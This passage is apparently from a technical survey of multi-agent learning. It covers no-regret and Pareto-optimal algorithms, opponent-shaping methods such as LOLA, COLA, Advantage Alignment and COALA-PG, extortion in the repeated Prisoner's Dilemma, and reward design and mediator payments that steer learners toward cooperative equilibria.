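Many standard no-regret rules have the same weakness, because they favor the actions that have done best so far, with only some smoothing. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that in some games, a strategist facing such a learner can do substantially better by varying its play than by using any fixed strategy. But if the learner has no swap regret, the strategist cannot do significantly better than with a fixed strategy. The learner can still lose to a fixed commitment, as the column player did in the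 teaching game.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an extreme case from auctions. If a bidder uses one of the vulnerable rules, the auctioneer can change the auction over time so that its revenue equals the full value of the goods to the bidder, leaving the bidder with no net gain. But the paper also cites contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a rule that others can manipulate, so resistance to manipulation is not enough to rank learning rules.

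### Menus of outcomes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare learning rules by how well they do against every possible strategist. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the strategist's, and commits to an algorithm. The strategist sees the algorithm and plays the sequence of moves that is best for itself over the whole game. This model fits a company or market operator that has to publish its algorithm and then face many unknown customers.

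One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it gives the learner at least as high a long-run average payoff whatever the strategist wants, and a higher one for at least one kind of strategist. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

To make this comparison, they replace each algorithm with its menu, the set of all outcomes that a strategist could bring about against it, including mixtures of them. Each outcome is a table showing how often each combination of actions occurred over many rounds, which is enough to work out both players' average payoffs. The strategist picks the table it likes best.

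In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a learner that plays tit for tat lets a strategist choose among permanent mutual cooperation, permanent mutual defection, taking turns defecting, and mixtures of these. A strategist with the usual payoffs gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 2 from taking turns, so it chooses cooperation, which also gives the learner 3. If the learner always defects, the strategist can choose only among outcomes in which the learner defects, so it defects too and both get 1.

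Tit for tat still does not dominate permanent defection. Against a strategist who prefers to cooperate whatever happens, the learner gets 4 by defecting but only 3 with tit for tat. Permanent defection has no swap regret in this game, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal algorithm can therefore lead to an outcome that is not Pareto-efficient.

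All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so a strategist has no reason to prefer facing one over another. Every no-regret algorithm's menu includes all the tables on this menu, and many include more. The main theorem concerns no-regret menus that are polytopes, shapes with finitely many flat faces. Such a menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when the tables that give the learner its lowest payoff are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu.

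In the three-action game, a no-regret learner averages at least 1, because always playing Right would earn 1. The schedule of 500 rounds of Up and 500 of Down holds the learner to exactly 1, and the resulting table is not on the no-swap-regret menu. A menu that includes this table fails the test because it adds another way to give the learner its worst payoff.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this kind of failure affects Follow the Regularized Leader, a large family of popular algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In large classes of games, some other algorithm dominates them, though that algorithm is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm.

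They recommend that designers start with the no-swap-regret menu, add tables that might benefit the learner, and then look for an algorithm that produces the resulting menu. A designer that thinks it knows what the strategist wants can add a table that suits them both and keep the no-regret guarantee in case it is wrong. But there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, so a designer still has to judge which strategists it is likely to meet. The theory also assumes that one side commits first, whereas in a learning equilibrium each designer's choice must be a best response to the other's.

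### Misinforming one's own agent

Even if everyone uses the same learning algorithm, users may still be able to choose the goal of their own copy. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) studied users who gain by misreporting their preferences to their own learning agents.

Suppose both players in the teaching game use naive learners. If the row player's user reports the true payoffs, the row player learns Down and its user gets 2. If the user overstates both payoffs for Up by 2, Up appears better than Down whatever the column player does. The row player then learns Up, the column player learns Right, and the row player's user gets a true payoff of 3. The column player's user also gets more, 2 instead of 1.

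The same trick is less benign in Chicken. If a user tells its agent that swerving always has a payoff of −1, the agent becomes one of Stone's bullies, which gain against an honest naive learner but crash against each other. So even if designers or users agree on a common algorithm, they still face much the same learning game unless they can also check one another's objectives.

### Learning tit-for-tat

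The constructions above mostly assume small games with a payoff table. Clifton and Riché tried to extend learning equilibrium to neural networks in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020). They look for a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, in which the learning algorithms are in equilibrium and maximise a measure of the players' joint welfare. An agent using their method, learning tit-for-tat, cooperates by learning to maximise that measure and punishes a partner that appears to be learning something else.

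The experiments measure the sum of the two agents' rewards. Each agent trains one network to maximise this sum and another to minimise its partner's reward. It sees its partner's actions but not the probabilities behind them, and even a cooperative partner makes some random moves while learning. The agent therefore has to infer from a series of actions whether its partner is cooperating.

At the end of each episode of 20 rounds, the agent compares two models of its partner's recent behaviour. The first assumes that the partner is also learning to maximise the sum, and the only unknown is how much the partner explores. The second is a flexible network fitted to the partner's actions. The agent repeatedly resamples its data and records the fraction of samples in which the flexible model fits better. If this fraction, smoothed over several episodes, exceeds a threshold q, the agent concludes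 that the partner has defected. A higher q makes the agent slower to reach that conclusion. Punishment lasts one episode, and the agent announces it so that the partner does not mistake it for a defection.

Clifton and Riché ran the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for each coin it takes and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. In both games, two learning tit-for-tat agents came to cooperate. An exploiter that knew q and defected only when it expected to escape detection also came to cooperate. Against a naive learner, the learning tit-for-tat agent kept punishing and received low payoffs itself.

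They then treated the choice of q as a learning game in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. One designer chose q for a learning tit-for-tat agent, while the other chose between such an agent and an exploiter. Over 4,000 rounds, the only equilibrium involved some exploitation, with average payoffs of −1.23 and −1.08. Against the most lenient version (q = 0.95), the best exploiter earned −0.98, compared with −1.06 for the best cooperative alternative. This 0.08 gain is small relative to the standard errors of up to 0.1. The same exploiter earned only −1.81 against the strictest version (q = 0.55). By the end of the runs, all pairs had converged to mutual cooperation.

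These simulations cover only a few kinds of opponent, so some other algorithm might still gain. Clifton and Riché also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. If the designers had to report them, each would have a reason to misreport. Changing the welfare measure may require new learning methods, because standard Q-learning can maximise a sum of rewards but not, for example, a product of the players' gains. The designers would have to agree in advance on the measure and on which algorithms count as cooperative, since an agent pursuing a different idea of fairness could be mistaken for a defector.

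## Simulations of agents that anticipate each other's learning

Clifton and Riché's agents need an agreed measure of joint welfare, but other researchers have each agent maximize its own payoff while accounting for its partner's learning. There are few theorems about which equilibrium such agents reach, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

This research started from the failure of learning agents to cooperate. According to Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Sandholm and Crites first showed in 1996 that two Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same with policy gradients, a form of gradient ascent that can train deep neural networks. In their version of the game, each player gets −1 a round for mutual cooperation and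 −2 for mutual defection, and two naive learners averaged −1.98.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the initials of the paper's title. Suppose that a single number x determines the agent's behaviour and y determines its partner's, and let V¹ and V² be their expected payoffs. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take one gradient step,

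Δy = η ∂V²/∂y,

where η is the assumed size of the step. The agent tries to raise its payoff after that step, which is approximately V¹ + Δy ∂V¹/∂y. Since Δy depends on x, the agent can influence it. Differentiating through the partner's step gives the LOLA gradient,

∂V¹/∂x + η (∂V¹/∂y)(∂²V²/∂x∂y).

The first term is the naive gradient. The second is how much the agent gains when y rises, multiplied by how much a change in x alters the partner's next step. If the agents have many parameters, these factors become a vector and a matrix.

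In the stag hunt, x and y are the probabilities of hunting stag, V¹ is 4xy + 3(1 − x) and V² is 4xy + 3(1 − y). The agent gains at the rate 4x as y rises, and the cross-derivative is 4, so the LOLA gradient is

4y − 3 + 16ηx.

When each agent plays stag with probability 1/2, the naive part of the gradient is −1 and the correction is 8η, so the agent moves towards stag when η exceeds 1/8. If η is 0.2 and each update changes the probability by a tenth of the gradient, two LOLA agents raise their probability of playing stag from 0.5 to 0.56, 0.66, 0.84 and then 1. Two naive learners reached hare in the same number of updates.

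This rule helps less when a designer controls only one of the agents. Suppose the same LOLA agent meets a naive learner that also starts at 1/2 and moves by a tenth of its gradient. The naive learner drifts towards hare faster than the LOLA agent pulls it back, and after a few updates the LOLA agent moves towards hare too. The pair does reach stag if η is 0.5, but that is five times the partner's true step size. Two agents that already hunt only hare continue to do so whatever η is, because each gets 3 regardless of what its partner does and so gains nothing by influencing it.

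The correction disappears in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. With the payoffs used earlier, if an agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent gets 1 − x + 3y on average and the partner gets 1 − y + 3x. The partner's gradient with respect to y is −1 for every x, so the agent cannot change the partner's next step. An agent can shape its partner only if the game is repeated and the agent's strategy reacts to earlier rounds.

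### LOLA in repeated games

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit for tat. When they estimated the gradients from sampled play, they averaged −1.17.

The experiments also included a small learning game between designers. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the row designer's first.

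| | Other agent is naive | Other agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A designer does better with LOLA whatever the other designer picks, and if both pick it, their agents come close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent scored against another. These results are encouraging for cases where several designers each choose a learning rule, but they cover only three rules, and Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary using a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

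In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with neural networks picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. These LOLA agents had access to their partner's network parameters. When they had to infer the parameters from the partner's moves, this figure fell to about 60 per cent, not far above chance.

LOLA also requires the agent to know its partner's payoffs and how fast the partner learns. It assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

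### Arrogant learners and attempted repairs

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show how this mistake can hurt both agents. In their example, two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. The first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y, so each would like to pedal forwards but both suffer if their forces don't cancel. Any pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the riders' losses then add up to zero. With a step size of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle at x + y = 4/3 instead, with an average loss of 4/9. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to yield, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

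Part of the remedy is a simpler rule, LookAhead, which predicts the partner's next step but treats that step as fixed. LookAhead converges to stable equilibria when it starts close enough to them and takes small enough steps. But it doesn't shape the partner, and LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for a reason the stag hunt illustrates. When each agent hunts stag with probability 1/2, the agent expects its partner to shift towards hare by η, which makes stag less attractive and lowers the agent's gradient from −1 to −1 − 4η. Foerster and colleagues left this effect out of the original LOLA. With both this effect and the shaping term, the gradient is −1 + 4η, so η has to exceed 1/4 rather than 1/8 for the agent to move towards stag.

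Stable Opponent Shaping combines LookAhead with a variable amount of shaping. It reduces the shaping when shaping would push the agents against LookAhead's direction, and when the agents approach an equilibrium. It keeps LookAhead's local convergence guarantee, reaches zero average loss in the tandem game, and learns tit for tat about as reliably as LOLA. But the guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the stag hunt, when each agent chooses stag with probability 1/2, LookAhead moves the agents towards hare, and the first reduction prevents shaping from reversing that direction. Two agents using Stable Opponent Shaping would therefore move towards hare however large η is.

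*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct LOLA's false assumption about the other agent. It trains two neural networks to produce consistent updates, meaning that each is the right shaping step given the update the other agent will actually make. An alternative is to have each agent assume that its partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes this too, and so on, but this calculation may never converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, six levels of this reasoning made the agents' assumptions about each other far less accurate than they were under plain LOLA.

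COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents came close to the highest total payoff but did not learn tit for tat. That matters to a lone designer, because a high total in self-play doesn't show that the agents would resist a defector. Willi and colleagues also proved that even consistent updates can push agents away from stable equilibria, so inconsistency cannot fully explain why LOLA does so.

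Another fault is that LOLA's behaviour depends on how a program represents its strategy. Suppose each stag hunter stores the log-odds of hunting stag, as neural networks commonly do, instead of the probability. At 1/2 each, the naive gradient is then −1/4 and the correction is η/8, so η must exceed 2 instead of 1/8 for the correction to outweigh the gradient. The game and the starting point are the same, but a designer who kept η at 0.2 would now get hare instead of stag. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a variant, POLA, which Duque and colleagues describe as unaffected by the choice of representation.

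### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues removed the imagined update altogether. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. A standard policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage A¹ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

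A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ.

Here t is the current round, γ is the discount factor, A² is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets shows whether the interaction has gone well for the agent so far. If it has, the agent favours actions that are good for its partner, and if not, actions that are bad for its partner.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the record is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the record is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. This works much like tit for tat, and the agents learned something resembling it in repeated dilemmas of 16 rounds.

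The derivation assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own payoff and chooses better actions exponentially more often. The agent still needs to estimate the partner's payoffs. Duque and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, LOLA's shaping term has a similar form. They also prove that the new term is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so it won't disturb agents that have found a good one, but it won't push two agents out of permanent defection either.

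Their other tests used harder games.

- **Coin Game.** Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect could not exploit them.
- **Negotiation Game.** Two agents bid between 0 and 5 for items that one values at 5 and the other at 1. With one item of each kind, both get 3 if they bid 5 for everything, and about 4.33 if each bids only 1 for the item it values less. But an agent that bids high against a restrained partner gets 4.67. Agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents started by bidding high, moved towards cooperation with each other, and resisted exploitation.
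- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents eat apples that regrow only if others remain nearby. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 a trained exploiter baseline, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on average, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

The last score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a designer should not expect a single run to match it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated market where companies can pay to reduce climate risk. Agents using the method shared those costs even without an outside incentive, while PPO agents did not coordinate. But the paper's analysis attributes part of the method's success in social dilemmas to a strong initial bias towards cooperation, which arises from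 the usual way of estimating advantages. If so, cooperation in these experiments is weaker evidence that the agents have learned to shape each other. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) also applied the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

### Shaping a whole learning history

An agent that looks one step ahead cannot plan to lose for a while to teach its partner. Lu and colleagues (2022) addressed this with M-FOS, which treats the partner's entire course of learning as one long game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain that each move in this long game is a choice of strategy for the next episode, and the reward is the payoff from that episode. The shaping agent then doesn't need a formula for how its partner learns, because it can find out by trial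 and error.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best way to use this power against a naive learner is extortion. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that some strategies force a rational partner into unequal cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, one such strategy defects after the partner defects and cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperates. The partner gets 1 if it always defects and 1.8, the most it can get in the long run, if it always cooperates. When the partner always cooperates, the extorter gets 3.4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A naive learner adjusting to this strategy will therefore tend to cooperate more, and the extorter will get most of the benefit.

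Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents, which maximise their payoff over many episodes of a partner's learning. With exact gradients and strategies made up of five probabilities, these agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two trained extorters then learned against each other, both became cooperative. The strategy above suggests why. Two agents that use it soon defect permanently and get 1 each, but either would get 1.8 by giving in to the other. As both start to give in, they approach mutual cooperation.

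Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another when they trained with a mixture of naive learners and other learning-aware agents. When they trained only with one another, they could not escape mutual defection, because no agent could watch a partner learn from episode to episode and discover that its own behaviour affected that learning.

Meulemans and colleagues introduced COALA-PG for neural networks, which have to learn from sampled play. Naive learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and then update once. A single action has a small effect on that update, but the update changes the partner's behaviour in all B games of the next batch. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with 1/B of the remaining payoff in its own game plus the average payoff across all later games, and sums these contributions instead of averaging them. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current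 game, which can obscure the benefits of shaping.

This correction made a large difference. In a mixed population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, although they had to infer each partner's type from play. They first induced the naive learners to defect less, then exploited them. Agents that used the M-FOS rule with the same network ended up defecting, although Lu and colleagues had used that rule to achieve cooperation in a simpler setting with small tables of probabilities and exact payoffs.

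Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and players can temporarily freeze each other. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with other methods and froze each other less often. When a naive learner played with a COALA-PG agent, the naive learner did most of the cleaning but earned more than it did with other kinds of partner.

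### Learning within a single encounter

These methods need a clear division between naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used sequence models, neural networks that choose each action based on everything that has happened so far in the current episode. Such an agent can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The same agent can therefore learn quickly within an episode and slowly across episodes, as training changes its parameters.

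Weis and colleagues had each agent play half of its 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that reacts only to the previous round, without telling it which kind of partner it had. They tried two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and makes actions with higher simulated payoffs more likely. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten independent runs that differed only in their random numbers.

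Further experiments separated the steps that lead to cooperation.

1. Agents that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and find the best response within the episode.
2. Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. Two extorters then trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during an episode, and training reinforced that change.

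Two variations support this explanation. When the population contained no fixed strategies, the agents did not need to learn to adapt within an episode, and they defected. They also defected when Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their partner was. Extra information can therefore lead to a worse outcome. An agent that already knows its partner has less reason to respond to the partner's behaviour, so the partner has less to gain from trying to shape what the agent does.

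The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five random seeds, the extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. All of these experiments used the same game, although Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data.

### Why shaping leads to cooperation or extortion

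Results from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show how much depends on who is learning and from whom.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Naive learners together | Mutual defection |
| Learning-aware agent with naive learners | Extortion |
| Learning-aware agents together from the start | Mutual defection |
| Two trained extorters together | Cooperation, though not in every run |
| Learning-aware agents and naive learners mixed | Learning-aware agents cooperate with each other |

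Meulemans and colleagues explain this pattern by two pressures. An agent that plays against partners that adapt quickly learns that it can influence others, so it moves from defection towards extortion. Playing against partners that do not give in teaches it to yield, which moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Cooperation requires both pressures, because without the first an agent has no reason to stop defecting, and with only the first it becomes an extorter.

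They use the same idea to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, so both pressures act on the agent. With many steps, the simulated partner has time to give in, and the agent plans for a compliant partner that doesn't exist. In simulations with 20 steps, both LOLA agents tried to extort each other and got low payoffs. One of the resulting strategies did extort a new naive learner. Adding a term for the partner's current strategy again improved the agents' results.

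A single designer can arrange the right mixture of training partners and keep both agents learning. With several designers, one may do better by training an extorter and then freezing it. Suppose two agents that keep learning reach mutual cooperation, as in the successful simulations, and an agent that keeps learning gives in to the fixed extorter described earlier. The designers' long-run payoffs are then as follows.

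| | Other agent keeps learning | Other agent is a fixed extorter |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps learning** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.4 |
| **Fixed extorter** | 3.4, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

This is again a game of Chicken, with extorters in place of Stone's bullies. LOLA did better than the other options in Foerster and colleagues' learning game partly because those options did not include an extorter with a fixed strategy.

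### Evidence without convergence guarantees

Simulations can show that a learning scheme can produce cooperation, and controlled comparisons can show what that cooperation depends on. Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, which told them more about its cause than another successful run would have. A single failure can also refute a general claim. For example, the tandem game refutes the claim that LOLA always helps the agents that use it.

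Most of these experiments include too few runs to estimate how often a scheme works. If ten independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With five runs, it could be as high as 45 per cent. These limits apply only to new runs with the same game, settings and population. M-FOS failed with a larger network, which shows that success may not carry over even when the game and the learning rule stay the same.

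Researchers also select their settings. Weis and colleagues searched over learning rates and other parameters for A2C and reported the best ones. A designer who controls all the agents can do the same by training many sets of agents and deploying the ones that cooperate. A designer who controls only one agent can select it only by testing candidates against partners that the designer has built or can obtain, and the partner the agent eventually meets may have learned from a different population.

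## Changing what learners are rewarded or paid for

Opponent shaping requires a special learning rule or a carefully mixed set of training partners. A designer can instead keep an ordinary learning rule and change the payoffs it learns from. The designer can rewrite the objective of an agent they own, or offer payments that make some outcomes more attractive to an agent somebody else owns.

### Rewards that serve a common goal

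Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, treat the choice of rewards as an engineering problem. They consider large systems of reinforcement learners with little or no central control, where a "world utility" scores the behaviour of the whole system. The designer has to give each learner a private utility so that learners pursuing their own utilities produce a high world utility.

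Wolpert and Tumer want agents' private utilities to be factored, meaning that when one agent changes its behaviour and the others do not, its private utility rises if and only if the world utility rises. Every Nash equilibrium of a factored system is a local maximum of the world utility. Private utilities that add up to the world utility may not be factored. For example, if every driver wants a short journey and the world utility is the sum of the drivers' utilities, rush-hour traffic still jams because each driver ignores the delay they cause to others.

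Giving every agent the world utility as its reward satisfies this condition, but it makes learning slow in a large system. Suppose 101 agents each randomly add 1 to the total or subtract 1. One agent's choice changes the total by 2, while the other 100 choices add noise with a standard deviation of 10. The agent would have to try each action about 100 times to bring the noise in its average reward down to 1. If its reward left out what the others contributed, one trial of each action would be enough. The marginal contributions that the two sensors received earlier are factored and also remove much of this noise. Wolpert and Tumer call this kind of reward the "wonderful life utility".

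The objectives also have to suit the learning rule. *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (Li and Marden, 2011) points out that a designer can choose the objectives and the rule separately by building a potential game. In such a game, whenever one agent alone switches action, a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Many learning rules, including gradient ascent and fictitious play, can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in potential games, so the designer can switch between them without redesigning the objectives.

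Li and Marden's own design extends this idea to agents that can communicate only with their neighbours. Each agent keeps estimates of everyone's choices and passes them to its neighbours. An agent's cost rises when the estimates differ and when they imply a poor result for the system. If the system's cost function is convex, every equilibrium is optimal as long as the communication network is connected and meets a mild further condition, such as having an odd number of agents.

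Convexity rules out inferior local optima, but the stag hunt has one because hunting hare together remains an equilibrium even when both agents receive the total payoff. Sharing the payoff this way can make that outcome less likely but cannot eliminate the equilibrium.

### Prosocial agents

Suppose an agent in the stag hunt adds λ times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner hunts stag with probability y, the agent's objective rises with its own probability of hunting stag at the rate

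4(1 + λ)y − 3.

The agent moves towards stag when y exceeds 3/(4(1 + λ)). Setting λ = 0 gives the earlier threshold of 3/4 for a selfish agent, and λ = 1 gives the threshold of 3/8 for one that follows the total payoff. When λ is 1/2, the threshold is 1/2, so two agents that start at 1/2 will end up hunting stag if both have a λ above 1/2.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved more generally that making either player more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium in every game with payoffs a > b ≥ d > c. Each player gets a if both choose the risky action and d if both play safe. If they choose differently, the safe player gets b and the risky player gets c.

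They also state that one agent can remove the worse equilibrium's basin altogether if it is prosocial enough, without being completely selfless. This is true only if b is larger than d. Suppose two hare hunters compete and get 2 each, while a lone hare hunter still gets 3. An agent with λ above 2 then hunts stag whatever its partner does, because this leaves more hares for the partner. A partner that learns this will hunt stag too. But in the original stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other agent hunts. Hunting stag alone doesn't help the partner, so an agent that is sure its partner will hunt hare hunts hare too, however large λ is.

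One prosocial agent can still lead both agents to hunt stag in the original game if the starting point is favourable. Suppose one agent is prosocial and the other selfish, and both start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag and move by a tenth of their gradients. If λ is 1, the prosocial agent's probability rises to 0.62 after two updates. By then its partner's probability has dropped to 0.34, which is below 3/8, so the prosocial agent starts moving back towards hare and both end there. If λ is 2, the prosocial agent's probability reaches 0.8 after one update and 0.98 after two. Its partner's drops to 0.4, then recovers to 0.42, and both end up hunting stag. The larger λ helps partly because it makes the prosocial agent's steps larger.

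Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations are consistent with this. In their matrix game, two stag hunters get 2 each, a hare hunter gets 1, and a lone stag hunter loses g. They trained 100 pairs of policy-gradient agents for 2,000 rounds at each setting, with a 5 per cent chance of a random action. Pairs reached the better equilibrium less often when g was large and more often when the agents were prosocial. Making only one agent prosocial also helped, although less reliably than one might expect from the theorem, because b equals d in this game.

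They then trained neural networks in three games on a five-by-five grid. In one of them, Harvest, picking a young plant gives 1 to the player who picks it, while picking a mature plant gives 2 to both players. Prosocial rewards improved coordination in all three games, though the improvement was smallest in a grid version of the stag hunt. When only one agent was prosocial, it earned more for itself than a selfish agent did in its place. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's payoff may therefore want to train it on an objective other than its own payoff.

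### Insuring the stag hunter

The risk of hunting stag alone is what keeps two selfish learners at hare. An outside party can remove that risk by promising to pay t to any hunter who hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. The rate at which a naive learner moves towards stag is then

4y + t(1 − y) − 3.

When y is 1/2, the rate is positive for any t above 2. Once both agents hunt stag, the promise costs nothing.

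With t = 3, the rate is y. If two learners each start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag and change it by a tenth of the rate at each update, they hunt only stag after eight updates. If each update follows one round, the expected payments to the pair total about 8.6 by then. After that, the two hunters together earn 2 more per round than they would by hunting hare.

If the outside party can also levy fines, it needs no money of its own. Suppose the hare hunter has to pay t to the stag hunter whenever the agents choose differently. The rate becomes 4y + t − 3, so a transfer of just over 1 is enough at y = 1/2. The transfer works better than the subsidy because it makes stag safer and hare less profitable.

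### Steering learners whose rules are unknown

These calculations assume the agents follow the gradient. Zhang and colleagues, whose no-regret learners mostly reached the worse stag hunt equilibrium, drop that assumption. In their setup, a mediator watches the learners play for T rounds and tries to steer them to a chosen pure equilibrium. It can promise payments but not impose fines. It knows the game and an upper limit on the learners' regret, but not their update rules.

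In a game where all players move once, at the same time, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays only players who choose their part of the target equilibrium. Each of them gets a small bonus α if all the other players do the same, and 1 + α otherwise. Playing the target action then earns at least α more than any alternative, whatever the others do.

Each departure from the target therefore adds at least α to a player's regret, counting the payments. If the average regret is r, a player departs in at most a fraction r/α of the rounds. The average payment is about α plus a multiple of r/α, because the designer makes the large payments only after departures. A larger bonus α gets players to follow the target sooner but costs more, and setting α near √r balances the two effects. Standard no-regret algorithms have an average regret of about 1/√T after T rounds, so both the average payment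 and the fraction of departures shrink like T^(−1/4). Reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

The average payment can go to zero, but no fixed total budget is large enough for every game and every no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing players that stay at the worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. Whenever the mediator offers enough to disturb that equilibrium, the players choose actions that collect more than 1/2 from the mediator. These payments exhaust the budget, while the players' regret stays within the permitted limit. A budget of 8.6 was enough for the pair of stag hunters because we knew how they learned.

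The target must also already be a Nash equilibrium if promised payments are to make it self-enforcing at no eventual cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed this in 2004, and Zhang and colleagues build on their work. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so a mediator that cannot fine defectors would have to pay each player at least 1 in every round.

Games with several moves are harder to steer, because the mediator may see only the moves players make and not what they would have done in other situations. If it sees their whole strategies, the rates above still hold. Otherwise, no fixed ceiling on the payment per round works in all games.

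The proof uses a stag hunt with n players. With probability 1/(n + 1), a given player acts alone and gets 1/2 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag. With the same probability, all the players move in turn from a random starting point, and each gets 1 if nobody hunts hare. Suppose everyone currently hunts hare. The mediator could reward a player for hunting stag when it acts alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. It could instead reward a player for hunting stag when it moves first and the next player hunts hare. A given player moves first with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment would have to exceed n/2 to make up for the 1/2 the player loses by hunting stag when alone.

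If the ceiling can grow with T, steering becomes possible again, but the average payment shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. Steering worked much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than this guarantee implies. They replaced the theoretical settings, which they call very extreme, with a fixed payment for insured players and a bonus that depended on the remaining distance from the target. In most of their test games, a payment of 8 or less brought learners using CFR+, an algorithm used to solve poker games, exactly to the target.

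A mediator that can also recommend actions in private can steer players to any correlated equilibrium, because obeying its recommendations is a pure strategy. In Chicken, it could lead the drivers to the arrangement described earlier, in which their payoffs sum to 5.33 on average. If the mediator sees full strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while it steers, at the slower rate of T^(−1/6).

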